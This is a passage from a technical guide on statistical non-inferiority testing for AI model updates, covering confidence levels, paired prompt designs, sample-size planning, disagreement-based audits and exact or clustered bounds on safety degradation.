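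Some companies choose a much lower confidence level. *Selecting a Model Based on Stripe Conversion*, a guide in OpenAI's developer cookbook, describes how HyperWrite, which makes AI writing tools, looked for a cheaper replacement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HyperWrite randomly assigned new users to different models and counted how many became paying customers. It used 85% confidence and 60% power, and would accept any fall of less than 30% in the share who paid if the savings justified it. The guide explains that traffic is expensive and that HyperWrite valued speed over strict thresholds.

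The guide calls this a non-inferiority test, but a model failed only if it was "significantly worse" than the current one. This is the no-detected-harm rule, and it changes the meaning of both percentages. The 15% error rate is the chance of rejecting a model that is just as good. The 60% power is the chance of detecting a true 30% drop, so a model with that drop would pass about 40% of the time, not 15%. Of the 4,550 users who had Claude, 42 paid. GPT-4.1 would have passed with 33 paying users out of 4,513, even though the 95% bound on the loss would then have been more than half of the conversions.

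In the event, both candidates did better than Claude: 58 of GPT-4.1's 4,513 users paid, as did 45 of the 4,557 who had GPT-4.1-mini. A proper non-inferiority test can be run on these numbers. Thirty per cent of Claude's conversion rate is 0.28 points, and the upper bounds on the loss are:

| One-sided confidence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
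| 97.5% | 0.07 | 0.34 |

GPT-4.1 passes at every confidence level. GPT-4.1-mini passes easily at 85% and barely at 95%, but fails at 97.5%, even though its observed conversion rate was higher than Claude's. Whether HyperWrite could use the smaller model would therefore have depended on the confidence level chosen.

An 85% confidence level may have been sensible for HyperWrite, because the company itself would bear the loss from a mistake, could see it in its sales figures, and could switch back. Unsafe answers harm users and other people, often without the developer's knowledge, and switching back does not undo the harm. At 80% power, an 85% bound needs about 43% fewer observations than a 95% bound, but this saving is less valuable in a safety evaluation. Each of HyperWrite's observations was a potential customer, whereas a safety evaluator can often get more observations by writing more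 prompts, running the models and judging the answers.

An 85% level could still be defensible for safety, for example if the failures are mild and easy to reverse, if the test only decides which candidates go on to a stricter one, or if the baseline is doing serious harm in the meantime. At the edge of the tolerance, an 85% level allows three times as many false releases as a 95% level. In each case the developer should be able to explain why the benefit justifies that increase, and a shortage of time or prompts is not a sufficient reason.

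### Who should decide, and when

How much harm to accept is a value judgement, and medicine has no formula for it. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry (EFSPI, 2025) objected that choosing how much of an existing drug's effect a new drug must preserve was a "subjective" decision that people often did not understand well. It wanted the FDA to require only proof that the new drug had some effect. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA's final version contained no new definition of M2, the largest acceptable loss of effect, which remains a matter of clinical judgement.

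Brom argues that deciding which error is worse "is not a statistical question" and has to be settled with whoever is accountable for the process. For a model update, that means the people who will answer for the harm should set the tolerance and the confidence level, with advice from specialists in each type of harm. The team that built the candidate should not set them, because it wants its work released. Statisticians can work out how many prompts each choice would need. The developer as a whole also profits from releases, so there is a good case for letting outside reviewers see and challenge these numbers for the most serious harms.

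The tolerance must be set before anyone sees the results. A developer who already knows that the bound is 1.06 can choose a tolerance of 1.2 and release the candidate, or choose 1.0 and keep the baseline, and can probably find a plausible argument for either. If the developer always picks a tolerance just above the bound, every candidate passes and the procedure no longer limits false releases to 5%.

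This can happen without any wish to cheat. Singh once used the largest difference that each source had reported as that source's tolerance, and the number of claims that appeared to rest on too few test items rose from 1 to 5. A later correction lowered it to 4, and that figure stood in the published version for ten days. Singh then withdrew the approach because those differences were results, and nobody had adopted them as tolerances. When Singh restored the registered tolerance of 2 points, the number returned to 1.

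## How does testing both models on the same items change the interval?

With a tolerance of 1.2 points, the candidate in the 1,000-prompt example passes only because the evaluators gave both models the same prompts and compared the answers prompt by prompt. If they had treated the two sets of results as unrelated, the same data would have given an upper bound of 1.48 points instead of 1.06, and the developer would have kept the baseline.

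### The variance of a difference

Score each answer 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not. On any one prompt, let x be the candidate's score minus its average score, and let y be the same quantity for the baseline. The difference between the two scores then lies x − y from its own average, and

(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy.

Averaged over all prompts, x² is the variance of the candidate's scores, y² is the variance of the baseline's, and xy is their covariance. So

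variance of the difference = candidate's variance + baseline's variance − 2 × covariance.

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. If the evaluators had drawn separate prompts for each model, the covariance would be zero and the two variances would add.

A pass/fail score with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0234 for the candidate and 0.0196 for the baseline. The covariance is the share of prompts on which both fail minus the product of the two failure rates, which is 0.014 − 0.024 × 0.020 = 0.0135. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.0160, or 0.0430 without the covariance. Dividing by 1,000 prompts and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.40 points with pairing and 0.66 without. The upper bound is the point estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, which is 1.06 points with pairing and 1.48 without.

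For pass/fail items there is a shorter route. Let b be the number of new failures, where only the candidate fails, and c the number of repaired ones, where only the baseline fails. The difference is +1 on b items, −1 on c items and 0 on all the others. Its average, (b − c)/n, is the point estimate of the degradation. The average of its square is (b + c)/n, and subtracting the square of the average gives the variance. The standard error is then

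√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 10, c = 6 and n = 1,000, this is √(16 − 0.016)/1,000, or 0.40 points again. Only the 16 discordant prompts contribute to the sum under the root; the 14 prompts that both models fail and the 970 that neither fails count only towards n.

The table keeps the totals at 24 failures for the candidate and 20 for the baseline, and changes only how far those failures overlap.

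| Both fail | Only candidate fails (b) | Only baseline fails (c) | Standard error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 14 | 10 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 24 | 20 | 0.66 | 1.49 |

Four discordant prompts are too few for this formula, and exact methods for small counts would give a higher bound in the top row. An unpaired analysis gives 1.48 in every row because it uses only the totals, so evaluators need to keep the result for each prompt. Without those results, the unpaired bound is usually a safe substitute, since it is too high whenever the models tend to fail on the same prompts. But evaluators who use it will reject good updates that would have passed a paired analysis.

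### Planning the number of items

For a candidate to pass 80% of the time, the tolerance has to be about 2.49 standard errors above its true degradation (1.645 for the confidence level and 0.84 for the power). Solving for the number of items gives

n = 6.18 × variance of the difference / (tolerance − true degradation)².

When the two models are equally safe, the variance of the difference equals the share of discordant items. If that share is 1.6% and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the developer needs 6.18 × 0.016/0.01², or about 990 items, with both models answering each one. With separate samples and a failure rate of 2% for each model, the variance is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, and the developer needs about 2,400 items per model. The total is about 4,800 different items, nearly five times as many as in the paired design.

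The next table gives the number of shared items for a tolerance of 1 point.

| Discordant items | If the models are equally safe | If the candidate is truly 0.4 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 310 | 860 |
| 1.6% | 990 | 2,750 |
| 5% | 3,090 | 8,580 |
| 10% | 6,180 | 17,170 |

Choosing a test size by assuming the models are equally safe is optimistic if the developer expects to accept small losses. A candidate that is 0.4 points worse is well within the tolerance, but it needs a test almost three times as large to have the same chance of passing as an equally safe candidate.

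The discordance rate isn't known before the test, but the developer can estimate it from earlier updates of the same kind or from a pilot on prompts that will not appear in the real test. If neither is available, the developer can use the sum of the two failure rates, which the discordance rate can't exceed. Two models that each fail on 2% of prompts can disagree on at most 4%, which would require about 2,470 prompts. So even in the worst case, a paired test needs about as many prompts as an unpaired test needs for each model.

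An easy mistake in this calculation is to take the answer from a calculator for separate samples and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the models' scores. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns that this gives half the required number of items when the calculator's figure reflects the variance of only one model. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items instead of the required 1,028. A developer who relied on it would run a test with far less power than planned and would probably keep the baseline for no good reason.

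### How much pairing saves

Miller is the usual source for the advice to analyse differences question by question. Miller argues that this pairing is a "free" reduction in variance because scores tend to be positively correlated even across unrelated models. Miller's example uses two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, and gives the reduction as one third, from 1/6 to 1/9.

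That figure appears to be a mistake. Each model's variance in the example is 1/12, so the two add up to 1/6. Subtracting twice the covariance of 1/24 leaves 1/12, a reduction of one half. When two models have equal variances, pairing cuts the variance of their difference by a proportion equal to their correlation. In the 1,000-prompt example, the correlation is 0.63 and the reduction is 63%.

In 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired formula always required fewer items than the unpaired one, by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, although Miller's own planning formula assumes a paired design. A factor of 2.15 corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.5. The comparisons measured accuracy and were between different models, such as Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B.

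An update often resembles its baseline more closely than that, and pairing can then narrow the interval much more. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) fine-tuned seven language models on Arabic dialects and tested each one before and after on the same 100 reading questions in each of six languages. The paired standard errors ranged from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones, depending on the model.

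The counts for Hebrew show why the range is so wide. Fine-tuning changed whether Qwen3-32B answered correctly on only one question out of 100, so the formula above gives a standard error of 1.0 point, against 4.7 for an unpaired analysis. For GPT-OSS-120B, fine-tuning changed correctness on 52 questions and raised the number of correct answers from 41 to 85. The standard error is 5.7 points with pairing and 6.1 without. Pairing does little when an update changes most of the answers, but the effect of such an update is usually large enough to detect without it. Pairing helps most when the update changes few answers and the developer is trying to rule out a small loss.

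In the same counts, fine-tuning changed no outcomes for some models in several languages. The formula then gives an interval of zero width, which 100 questions can't justify. An evaluator needs a different method when discordant items are this rare.

### When a model disagrees with itself

The fine-tuning study took each model's most probable answer, so its answers weren't random. Most people use language models with some randomness. That randomness varies the two models' answers independently, so pairing can't remove the variation.

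Suppose a model always refuses 967 of the 1,000 prompts and has a 60% chance of answering each of the other 33 unsafely on each run, for a failure rate of about 2%. If the evaluators compared the model with an exact copy of itself, each of the 33 prompts would be discordant with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so they should expect about 16 discordant prompts, the same number as in the example. The example's counts therefore don't rule out that the candidate and the baseline are the same model.

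In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens with harmful requests. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts, each five times at each of several temperatures. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word.) A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed at least once in the five runs on 12.6% to 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, it changed on 4.9% to 12.0%. Larsen attributes this to the hardware effect that Potraghloo and colleagues also encountered, and to the judge, which sometimes labelled similar answers differently.

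Those percentages cover five runs, but a comparison with one answer per model has only two. Larsen's stability scores imply that two single runs of the same model at temperature 1 would receive different labels on roughly 6% to 13% of prompts. If all of these differences were between safe and unsafe, ruling out a loss of 1 point would require about 3,700 to 8,000 prompts, even if the candidate had the same weights as the baseline. The real number would be lower, since some of the differences are between a partial and a full answer, and a developer may count both as failures. Larsen is the paper's only author, the models are small, and the least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text. Still, a developer who assumes that two similar models will agree on nearly every prompt may plan a test with far too few prompts.

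Random answers also weaken the correlation that pairing depends on. In Miller's example with a correlation of 0.5, the scores are probabilities with no randomness in them. If each model gives one random answer per question, correct with that same probability, each model's variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4 while the covariance stays at 1/24. Pairing then reduces the variance by only a sixth.

### Several answers per prompt

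Evaluators can reduce this variation by collecting several answers from each model to each prompt and averaging them. With K answers per prompt from each model, Miller's formula for the variance of the estimated difference amounts to

(variance between items + variance between answers / K) / n.

The variance between items measures how much the gap between the two models' failure probabilities varies from prompt to prompt. The variance between answers is the sum of the two models' variances when each answers the same prompt repeatedly. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the variance between answers. If the updated model is an exact copy of the baseline, the gap is zero on every prompt, so all the variance is between answers, and collecting ten answers per prompt from each model instead of one would cut it by 90%.

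The table shows the standard error in points on 1,000 prompts, assuming it is 0.40 with one answer per prompt. Each column assumes a different share of that one-answer variance comes from the answers.

| Answers per prompt | 20% from answers | 50% from answers | 80% from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
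| No limit | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. The size of the benefit depends on which column applies, and the best measurements for deciding that come from tests of correctness. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that answers usually varied more than questions did. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half the standard error due to the answers, so the answers accounted for at least 80% of the variance. The ratio of the two standard errors was about one to six for two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, which is the case closest to an update and its baseline.

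Wang also worked out what this means for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Design | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 6 points | 11 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang's rule of thumb for a test with one answer per question is that the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This works fairly well for the 1,000 prompts, where the standard error is 0.44 points for the baseline's failure rate and 0.40 for the paired difference. But Wang notes that all the data come from tests of correctness. Safety tests may behave differently, since most models refuse most harmful prompts every time and most of the variation comes from a few borderline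 ones.

For a fixed number of answers, using more prompts lowers the standard error more than repeating prompts does. In the middle column of the earlier table, five answers to each of 1,000 prompts would bring the standard error down to 0.31 points, while single answers to 5,000 different prompts would bring it down to 0.18. Adding new prompts is therefore better than repeating old ones, unless good new prompts are hard to get, for instance because specialists have to write them.

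Five answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the evaluator should average each model's answers to a prompt, subtract one average from the other, and compute the standard error from the resulting 1,000 differences. The formula with b and c no longer applies, because the differences can now be fractions, but the general formula for the variance still does. In the middle column, treating the 5,000 pairs of answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.18 instead of 0.31, and an upper bound about 0.2 points too low.

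The majority verdict on each prompt is also the wrong input for a bound on degradation, because it can hide an increase in harmful answers. If a model gives instructions for a weapon in one answer out of five, the majority verdict is "safe", although one user in five who asks gets the instructions. An update that raised this to two in five would double the harm on that prompt and leave the majority verdict unchanged. Wang makes the general point that averaging preserves the mean score, whereas majority voting changes it. The majority verdict is a sensible way to decide whether a model generally refuses a particular request. Larsen recommends several samples per prompt partly because a single sample often differs from the majority, matching it only 90.3% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.

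Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness in a model's answers, although this takes less compute than averaging repeated answers. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly on a true/false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. This removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Wang saw something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variation came from the questions at temperature 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, but the total was about the same. A more basic objection for safety tests is that if users will get the model at temperature 1, a test at temperature 0 measures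 the failure rate at a setting they will never use.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Having a person judge whether answers are correct or safe usually takes much more work than running two models on a prompt. Only discordant items affect the difference, which can save much of this labour when the models choose from a fixed set of outputs, as a content filter does when it marks each message as allowed or blocked.

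Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from a simple identity. Suppose the loss on an item depends only on the model's prediction and the correct answer. Whenever the two models make the same prediction, they have the same loss, and the difference is zero whatever the correct answer turns out to be. For pass/fail scoring it follows that

degradation ≤ disagreement rate.

If an old and a new filter disagree on 0.5% of messages, the new one can't have raised the error rate by more than 0.5 percentage points. We can calculate this limit without knowing which messages were harmful.

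Balachandran proposes a two-stage audit. In the first stage, both models run on unlabelled traffic, and the auditor computes an upper confidence bound on how often they disagree. If that bound is below the tolerance, the update passes without any labelling. Otherwise, in the second stage, people label a random sample of the disagreements. The auditor weights each labelled disagreement to represent the ones left out, so if one in four is sampled, each counts four times. The update passes when the upper bound on the degradation falls below the tolerance. Both stages use confidence sequences, so the auditor can check the result continuously and stop at any time.

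If two filters disagree on 5% of messages, an ordinary fixed-size test needs about 3,090 messages to rule out a loss of 1 point, but only the about 155 messages on which the filters disagree need labels. The rest only have to be run through both filters.

The bound is valid only if the decision to label an item doesn't depend on whether a model got it wrong. If the auditor sends an item for labelling because a user complained about it, the sample will contain too many errors of the kind that users notice. An automated judge may suggest which disagreements look suspicious if every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection, because a bad judge then wastes labels without biasing the result.

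Balachandran tested the audit by replaying data with known correct answers. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of 1,672 audits of harmless updates ended without any labels, and 90% needed at most 188. In the 163 audits where the models disagreed on more than 1% of items, the median was 327 labels. A version that used the same statistical method but labelled every item needed a median of 2,906.

The disagreement rate sets an upper limit on the damage but doesn't measure it. In the same experiments, halving the rank of a model's final layer to improve efficiency, which an engineer might expect to be harmless, produced a median disagreement of 15% and lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points. In one group of fine-tuned language models, repeating the training with a different random seed could also change many predictions. Because high disagreement may or may not mean harm, the second stage needs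 labels.

These results come from a preprint by a single independent author, and most of the 785 updates were small classifiers retrained on top of fixed features. Many had disagreement rates close to zero, which is the easiest case for the first stage. Seventy were fine-tuned language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, used for classification, and their disagreement rates reached 31%. A developer whose updates are more like these language models should expect to pay for labels more often than the 56% suggests.

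The method doesn't cover open-ended answers, as Balachandran says. Two language models almost never write the same text in reply to a request for help with a crime, so comparing their texts gives a bound close to 100%, which is useless. Comparing "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts instead doesn't solve the problem, because someone or something has to judge each answer first, and the method was meant to avoid that labelling.

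An automated judge could supply those verdicts cheaply, but matching verdicts don't guarantee equal harm. The judge may mark both answers as safe when the candidate has given usable instructions in an innocent tone. People will miss such cases if they review only the prompts on which the judge's verdicts differ. A developer can still send the prompts with differing verdicts to reviewers first, since they are likely to be informative. But reviewers also need a random sample of the prompts with matching verdicts to keep the bound valid for the failures that people would recognise.

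## How is the bound computed when failures are rare or items are related?

The upper bound of 1.06 points in the 1,000-prompt example comes from a formula that assumes the observed degradation is normally distributed around the true degradation. This is a good approximation with hundreds of discordant prompts, but the example has only 16 (10 new failures and 6 repaired ones). Several other methods give one-sided 95% bounds for the same counts, and these bounds differ a great deal.

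| Method | Upper bound (points) | Below the tolerance of 1.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 1.06 | yes |
| Bootstrap | 1.1 | yes |
| Score interval | 1.13 | yes |
| Hybrid score interval | 1.14 | yes |
| Tail-area interval | 1.17 | yes |
| Exact, new and repaired failures | 1.61 | no |
| Exact, new failures only | 1.69 | no |
| Empirical Bernstein | 3.2 | no |
| Hoeffding | 8.1 | no |

A developer who picked the method after seeing the data could therefore justify either decision. The developer has to fix both the method and the tolerance in advance, and the choice of method depends on the assumptions behind each one.

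### Where the normal formula fails

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is small, but the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so most of the models made mistakes much more often than safety failures usually occur.

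Intervals can perform far worse on paired data. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) calculated the coverage of ten kinds of 95% interval at 9,100 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs) and true rates. The table shows four of them. Its last column gives the average probability that the upper limit falls below the true difference, which is the error that lets a bad update through. That probability should be about 2.5%.

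| 95% interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Upper limit too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 85.4% | 0.06% | 12.6% |
| "Exact", given the number of discordant pairs | 78.2% | 0.06% | 20.8% |
| Hybrid score | 96.7% | 90.3% | 2.1% |
| Tail-area | 97.7% | 95.5% | 1.2% |

More items do not make the normal interval reliable if discordant pairs stay rare. Newcombe also tried samples of 1,000 to 100,000 pairs in which the expected number of discordant pairs was between 0.5 and 50, and the normal interval's coverage fell as low as 39.6%. When the expected number is 0.5, a sample has no discordant pairs about 61% of the time, and the normal interval then has zero width and misses the true value. Bowyer and colleagues' claim that normal intervals work well with thousands of examples is true of ordinary accuracy tests but can be badly wrong when failures are rare.

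The 1,000-prompt test is large enough to avoid the worst of this problem, but not all of it. If a candidate repairs nothing and its true degradation is exactly 1.2 points, the expected number of new failures is 12. The normal formula passes this candidate if it has 7 or fewer new failures, which happens about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The score and exact methods pass it only if it has 6 or fewer, which happens about 4.5% of the time. With a test large enough to raise the expected number of new failures to 100, the normal formula would wrongly pass such a candidate about 6% of the time.

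People who mostly compare accuracy may never run into this problem. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed language models with their originals, Singh found a median discordance of 12%, or 120 items per 1,000.

The bootstrap does not fix this problem either. Here it takes the 95th percentile of the degradations in thousands of resamples. If the original data contain no discordant prompts, neither does any resample, and the bound is zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals had too little coverage in small samples. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, and there is little reason to use it for a plain difference in failure rates.

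### Score and hybrid intervals

The normal formula computes the standard error once, from the observed counts. If few failures happen to turn up, the estimate and its standard error are both too small, and both errors make the upper bound too low. A score interval avoids this by recomputing the standard error for each possible degradation δ, assuming δ is the true value. The upper bound is the largest δ for which the observed result would not be surprisingly low.

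Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, derived this interval for paired data. With b new failures and c repaired ones among n items, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the δ that solves

(nδ − (b − c)) / √(n(2q + δ − δ²)) = 1.645.

Here q is the most likely rate of repaired failures if the degradation is δ. It is the larger root of

2nq² + ((2n − b + c)δ − b − c)q − cδ(1 − δ) = 0.

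A computer finds δ by trial and error. For the 1,000 prompts, δ is 1.13 points, which leaves a margin of 0.07 points, half the margin from the normal formula.

Tango tested the method on simulated treatments that were worse than the standard by exactly the tolerance, 10 points, so a 5% test should have passed 5% of them. The score test passed between 3.6% and 5.3%. The test based on the normal formula did worst when all the discordant pairs went against the new treatment, as they would for an update that breaks some refusals and repairs none. In that case, it passed 18.7% of the treatments with 30 pairs and 8.7% with 80.

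One of Tango's examples is a trial that tested two ways to disinfect contact lenses, both on the same 44 patients. Heat worked for all of them and hydrogen peroxide for 43. The original analysis followed the no-detected-harm rule, concluding that the methods were equivalent because it found no significant difference. With a tolerance of 10 points, hydrogen peroxide narrowly passes, because the score bound on the loss is 9.6. The normal formula would have given 6.0, which would have made the margin look comfortable. An exact bound on new failures would have been about 10.3, and hydrogen peroxide would have narrowly failed.

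Newcombe offers a hybrid that needs no trial and error. It starts with a separate score interval for each model's failure rate, using a formula published by Edwin Wilson in 1927. Let u be the distance from the candidate's observed rate up to its upper limit, and l the distance from the baseline's observed rate down to its lower limit. The bound is

point estimate + √(u² − 2φul + l²),

where φ is the correlation between the two models' results, slightly reduced as a precaution. In the example u is 0.93 points, l is 0.61 and φ is 0.61, which gives 1.14.

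Oddly, the hybrid's bound depends on how many items both models fail. With 54 pairs and no discordant ones, the upper end of its two-sided 95% interval is 6.6 points if neither model ever fails, but 3.5 if both fail on half the items. An exact limit is 6.6 in both cases, so the hybrid is less trustworthy when both models fail about half the items.

Newcombe's tail-area interval adds up the probabilities of all results at least as favourable as the observed one. It had the best worst-case coverage of the ten methods but needs specialised software. The other two are easier to find. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* sets out the hybrid formula step by step, and *Paired contrasts*, a guide to software in the R language, runs several methods on the same data set of 21 pairs. On those data, the normal interval runs from −52.9 to −4.2 points and excludes zero, even with a correction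 for small samples, while Tango's, with a similar correction, runs from −56.1 to 3.1 and includes it.

### Exact bounds

An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound uses no approximation. For a single kind of event, such as a new failure, it is the highest true rate at which the observed count or fewer would occur at least 5% of the time. Ten new failures in 1,000 prompts give a bound of 1.69%. Repaired failures can only lower the degradation, so the degradation can't exceed the rate of new failures, and 1.69 percentage points is a valid bound on it too.

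This bound ignores the six repaired failures, so as the number of prompts grows, it approaches the true rate of new failures rather than the degradation. This is a serious drawback when models answer with some randomness. For the two identical models in the earlier example, which disagree on about 1.6% of prompts, the bound could not fall below 0.8 points however many prompts were tested.

When repairs are counted as well, the bound on the net loss is an upper bound on new failures minus a lower bound on repaired ones. If each of these two bounds has an error rate of 2.5%, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%. In the example, the net bound is 1.83 − 0.22 = 1.61 points.

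*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) uses the two-sided form of this method to compare broken and repaired versions of a system on 542 items. The results differed on only three items, all of which the broken version passed and the repaired version failed. The observed difference was −0.55 percentage points, with an interval from −1.79 to 0.72. The normal approximation would have given an interval from −1.18 to 0.07, which is close to a significant loss based on only three items.

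The guarantee usually keeps the error rate of exact bounds below 5%, so good candidates fail more often than necessary. The mid-p method is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe mid-p tests as a balance between overly conservative exact methods and approximate ones that often exceed their stated error rate.

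Some methods called "exact" do not give this guarantee for the degradation. The one in Newcombe's table treats the observed number of discordant items as fixed and computes an exact interval only for how those items split between new failures and repairs. On the 1,000 prompts, it gives a bound of 1.03 points, lower than the bound from the normal formula, because it treats the 1.6% discordance as known. If the candidate had caused ten new failures and repaired none, the bound would have equaled the point estimate of 1.0 points at any confidence level.

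### When no item is discordant

If two models give the same verdicts on all 300 prompts, the normal interval again has zero width, so its upper bound is zero.

If the true rate of new failures is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99% for 300 prompts. For small p, this is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. At 97.5% confidence, the 3 becomes 3.7.

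Tango's equation has a simple solution in this case, z²/(n + z²) with z = 1.645, or 0.89 points for 300 prompts. This bound is a little too low, because a candidate with a true new-failure rate of 0.89% and no repairs would show no new failures in 6.8% of such tests rather than the intended 5%. The exact bound is safer here and just as easy to compute. Bayesian methods, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small tests, give nearly the same answer as the exact bound if the prior treats every rate of new failures as equally likely.

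Under the rule of three, strict tolerances require many prompts. This table gives the approximate number needed for the exact bound on new failures to reach a given level.

| New failures observed | Bound of 1 point | Bound of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 |

Meeting the 0.05-point tolerance suggested earlier for requests about weapons would take about 6,000 prompts with no new failures. A test of the minimum size will often fail even when the update is within tolerance. If the true rate of new failures is 0.05%, half of a 0.1-point tolerance, a test of 3,000 prompts has only a 22% chance of producing none. The developer also can't run 3,000 prompts, see one failure and extend the test to 4,700 as if that had been the plan, because the extra attempt raises the error rate.

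### Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein bounds

The binomial methods need pass/fail results. If a judge gives each answer a harm score anywhere between 0 and 1, the difference between two models can be any number from −1 to 1, and Hoeffding's inequality still gives a valid bound. It adds

√(2 ln(1/0.05) / n)

to the observed degradation. For 1,000 prompts this is 7.7 points, which makes the bound 8.1.

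This expression doesn't include the discordance or the variance. Because the inequality must hold for any two models, the margin is as wide for a pair that disagree on 16 prompts as for a pair that disagree on every prompt, half the time in each direction. Pairing therefore doesn't tighten Hoeffding's bound. The developer would need about 94,000 prompts to bring the bound below 1.2 points with the same observed loss of 0.4 points.

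The earlier simulations by Zhang and colleagues show the bound in more favourable conditions, because every difference was either −0.2 or +0.2 and the scores therefore varied almost as much as their range allowed. On a single slice with 512 observations, the Hoeffding rule released the slightly unacceptable candidate in 0.36% of trials, compared with 2.9% for the exact test. By a normal approximation, it would pass the good candidate in about 82% of trials, compared with 96% for the exact test.

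A narrower range would tighten the bound, but the evaluator must justify it before seeing the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the smallest and largest observed differences are not automatically valid limits for the whole population.

An empirical-Bernstein bound does use the observed variance V. A common version for differences between −1 and 1 adds

√(2V ln(2/0.05) / n) + 14 ln(2/0.05) / (3(n − 1)).

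In the example, the first term is 1.1 points, reflecting the low discordance. The second is 1.7 points and allows for rare, large differences that the sample may have missed. The full bound is 3.2 points. The second term shrinks quickly as the test grows, so with 10,000 prompts and the same rates the bound would be 0.9 points, compared with 2.8 for Hoeffding and 0.6 for the normal formula.

### Translations, paraphrases and other related items

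All of these methods assume that the items are independent, including the ones that assume nothing else. Safety test sets often violate this assumption because evaluators may write each request in five ways or translate it into ten languages. An update that makes a model answer a request in English will often make it answer in French as well, so ten new failures may be the same failure counted ten times.

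The remedy for the normal formula is a clustered standard error, which Miller gives for paired differences. Let d be the difference between the two models on an item and d̄ the average over all n items. Then

standard error = √( Σ over groups ( Σ over items in the group (d − d̄) )² ) / n.

This formula adds the deviations within a group before squaring, instead of squaring each item's deviation separately as the ordinary formula does, so failures that occur together add more to the total.

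Suppose the 1,000 prompts are really 200 requests in five wordings each. The result then depends on where the 16 discordant prompts fall.

| Discordant prompts | Standard error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All in different requests | 0.40 | 1.06 |
| In pairs: five requests with two new failures, three with two repaired | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| Bunched: two requests with five new failures, one with five repaired, one with one repaired | 0.87 | 1.83 |

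The observed degradation is 0.4 points in every row, but the candidate passes only in the first row. Grouping can also reduce the standard error. If the candidate fails on one wording of a request and the baseline fails on another, the two differences cancel within the group.

Miller measured how much the standard error of a single model's score grows when related questions are treated as clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it grew by a factor of 3.05, from 0.44 to 1.34. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, where the same mathematics problems appear in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the required number of items grows with the square of the standard error, DROP needs about nine times as many questions as it would if they were independent to reach the same precision.

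The factor for a difference between two models may be smaller, because a passage that is hard for both models affects both scores and its effect largely cancels. It may be larger if, for example, an update weakens refusals on one topic and every paraphrase on that topic fails together. The evaluator therefore has to compute the factor from the paired data.

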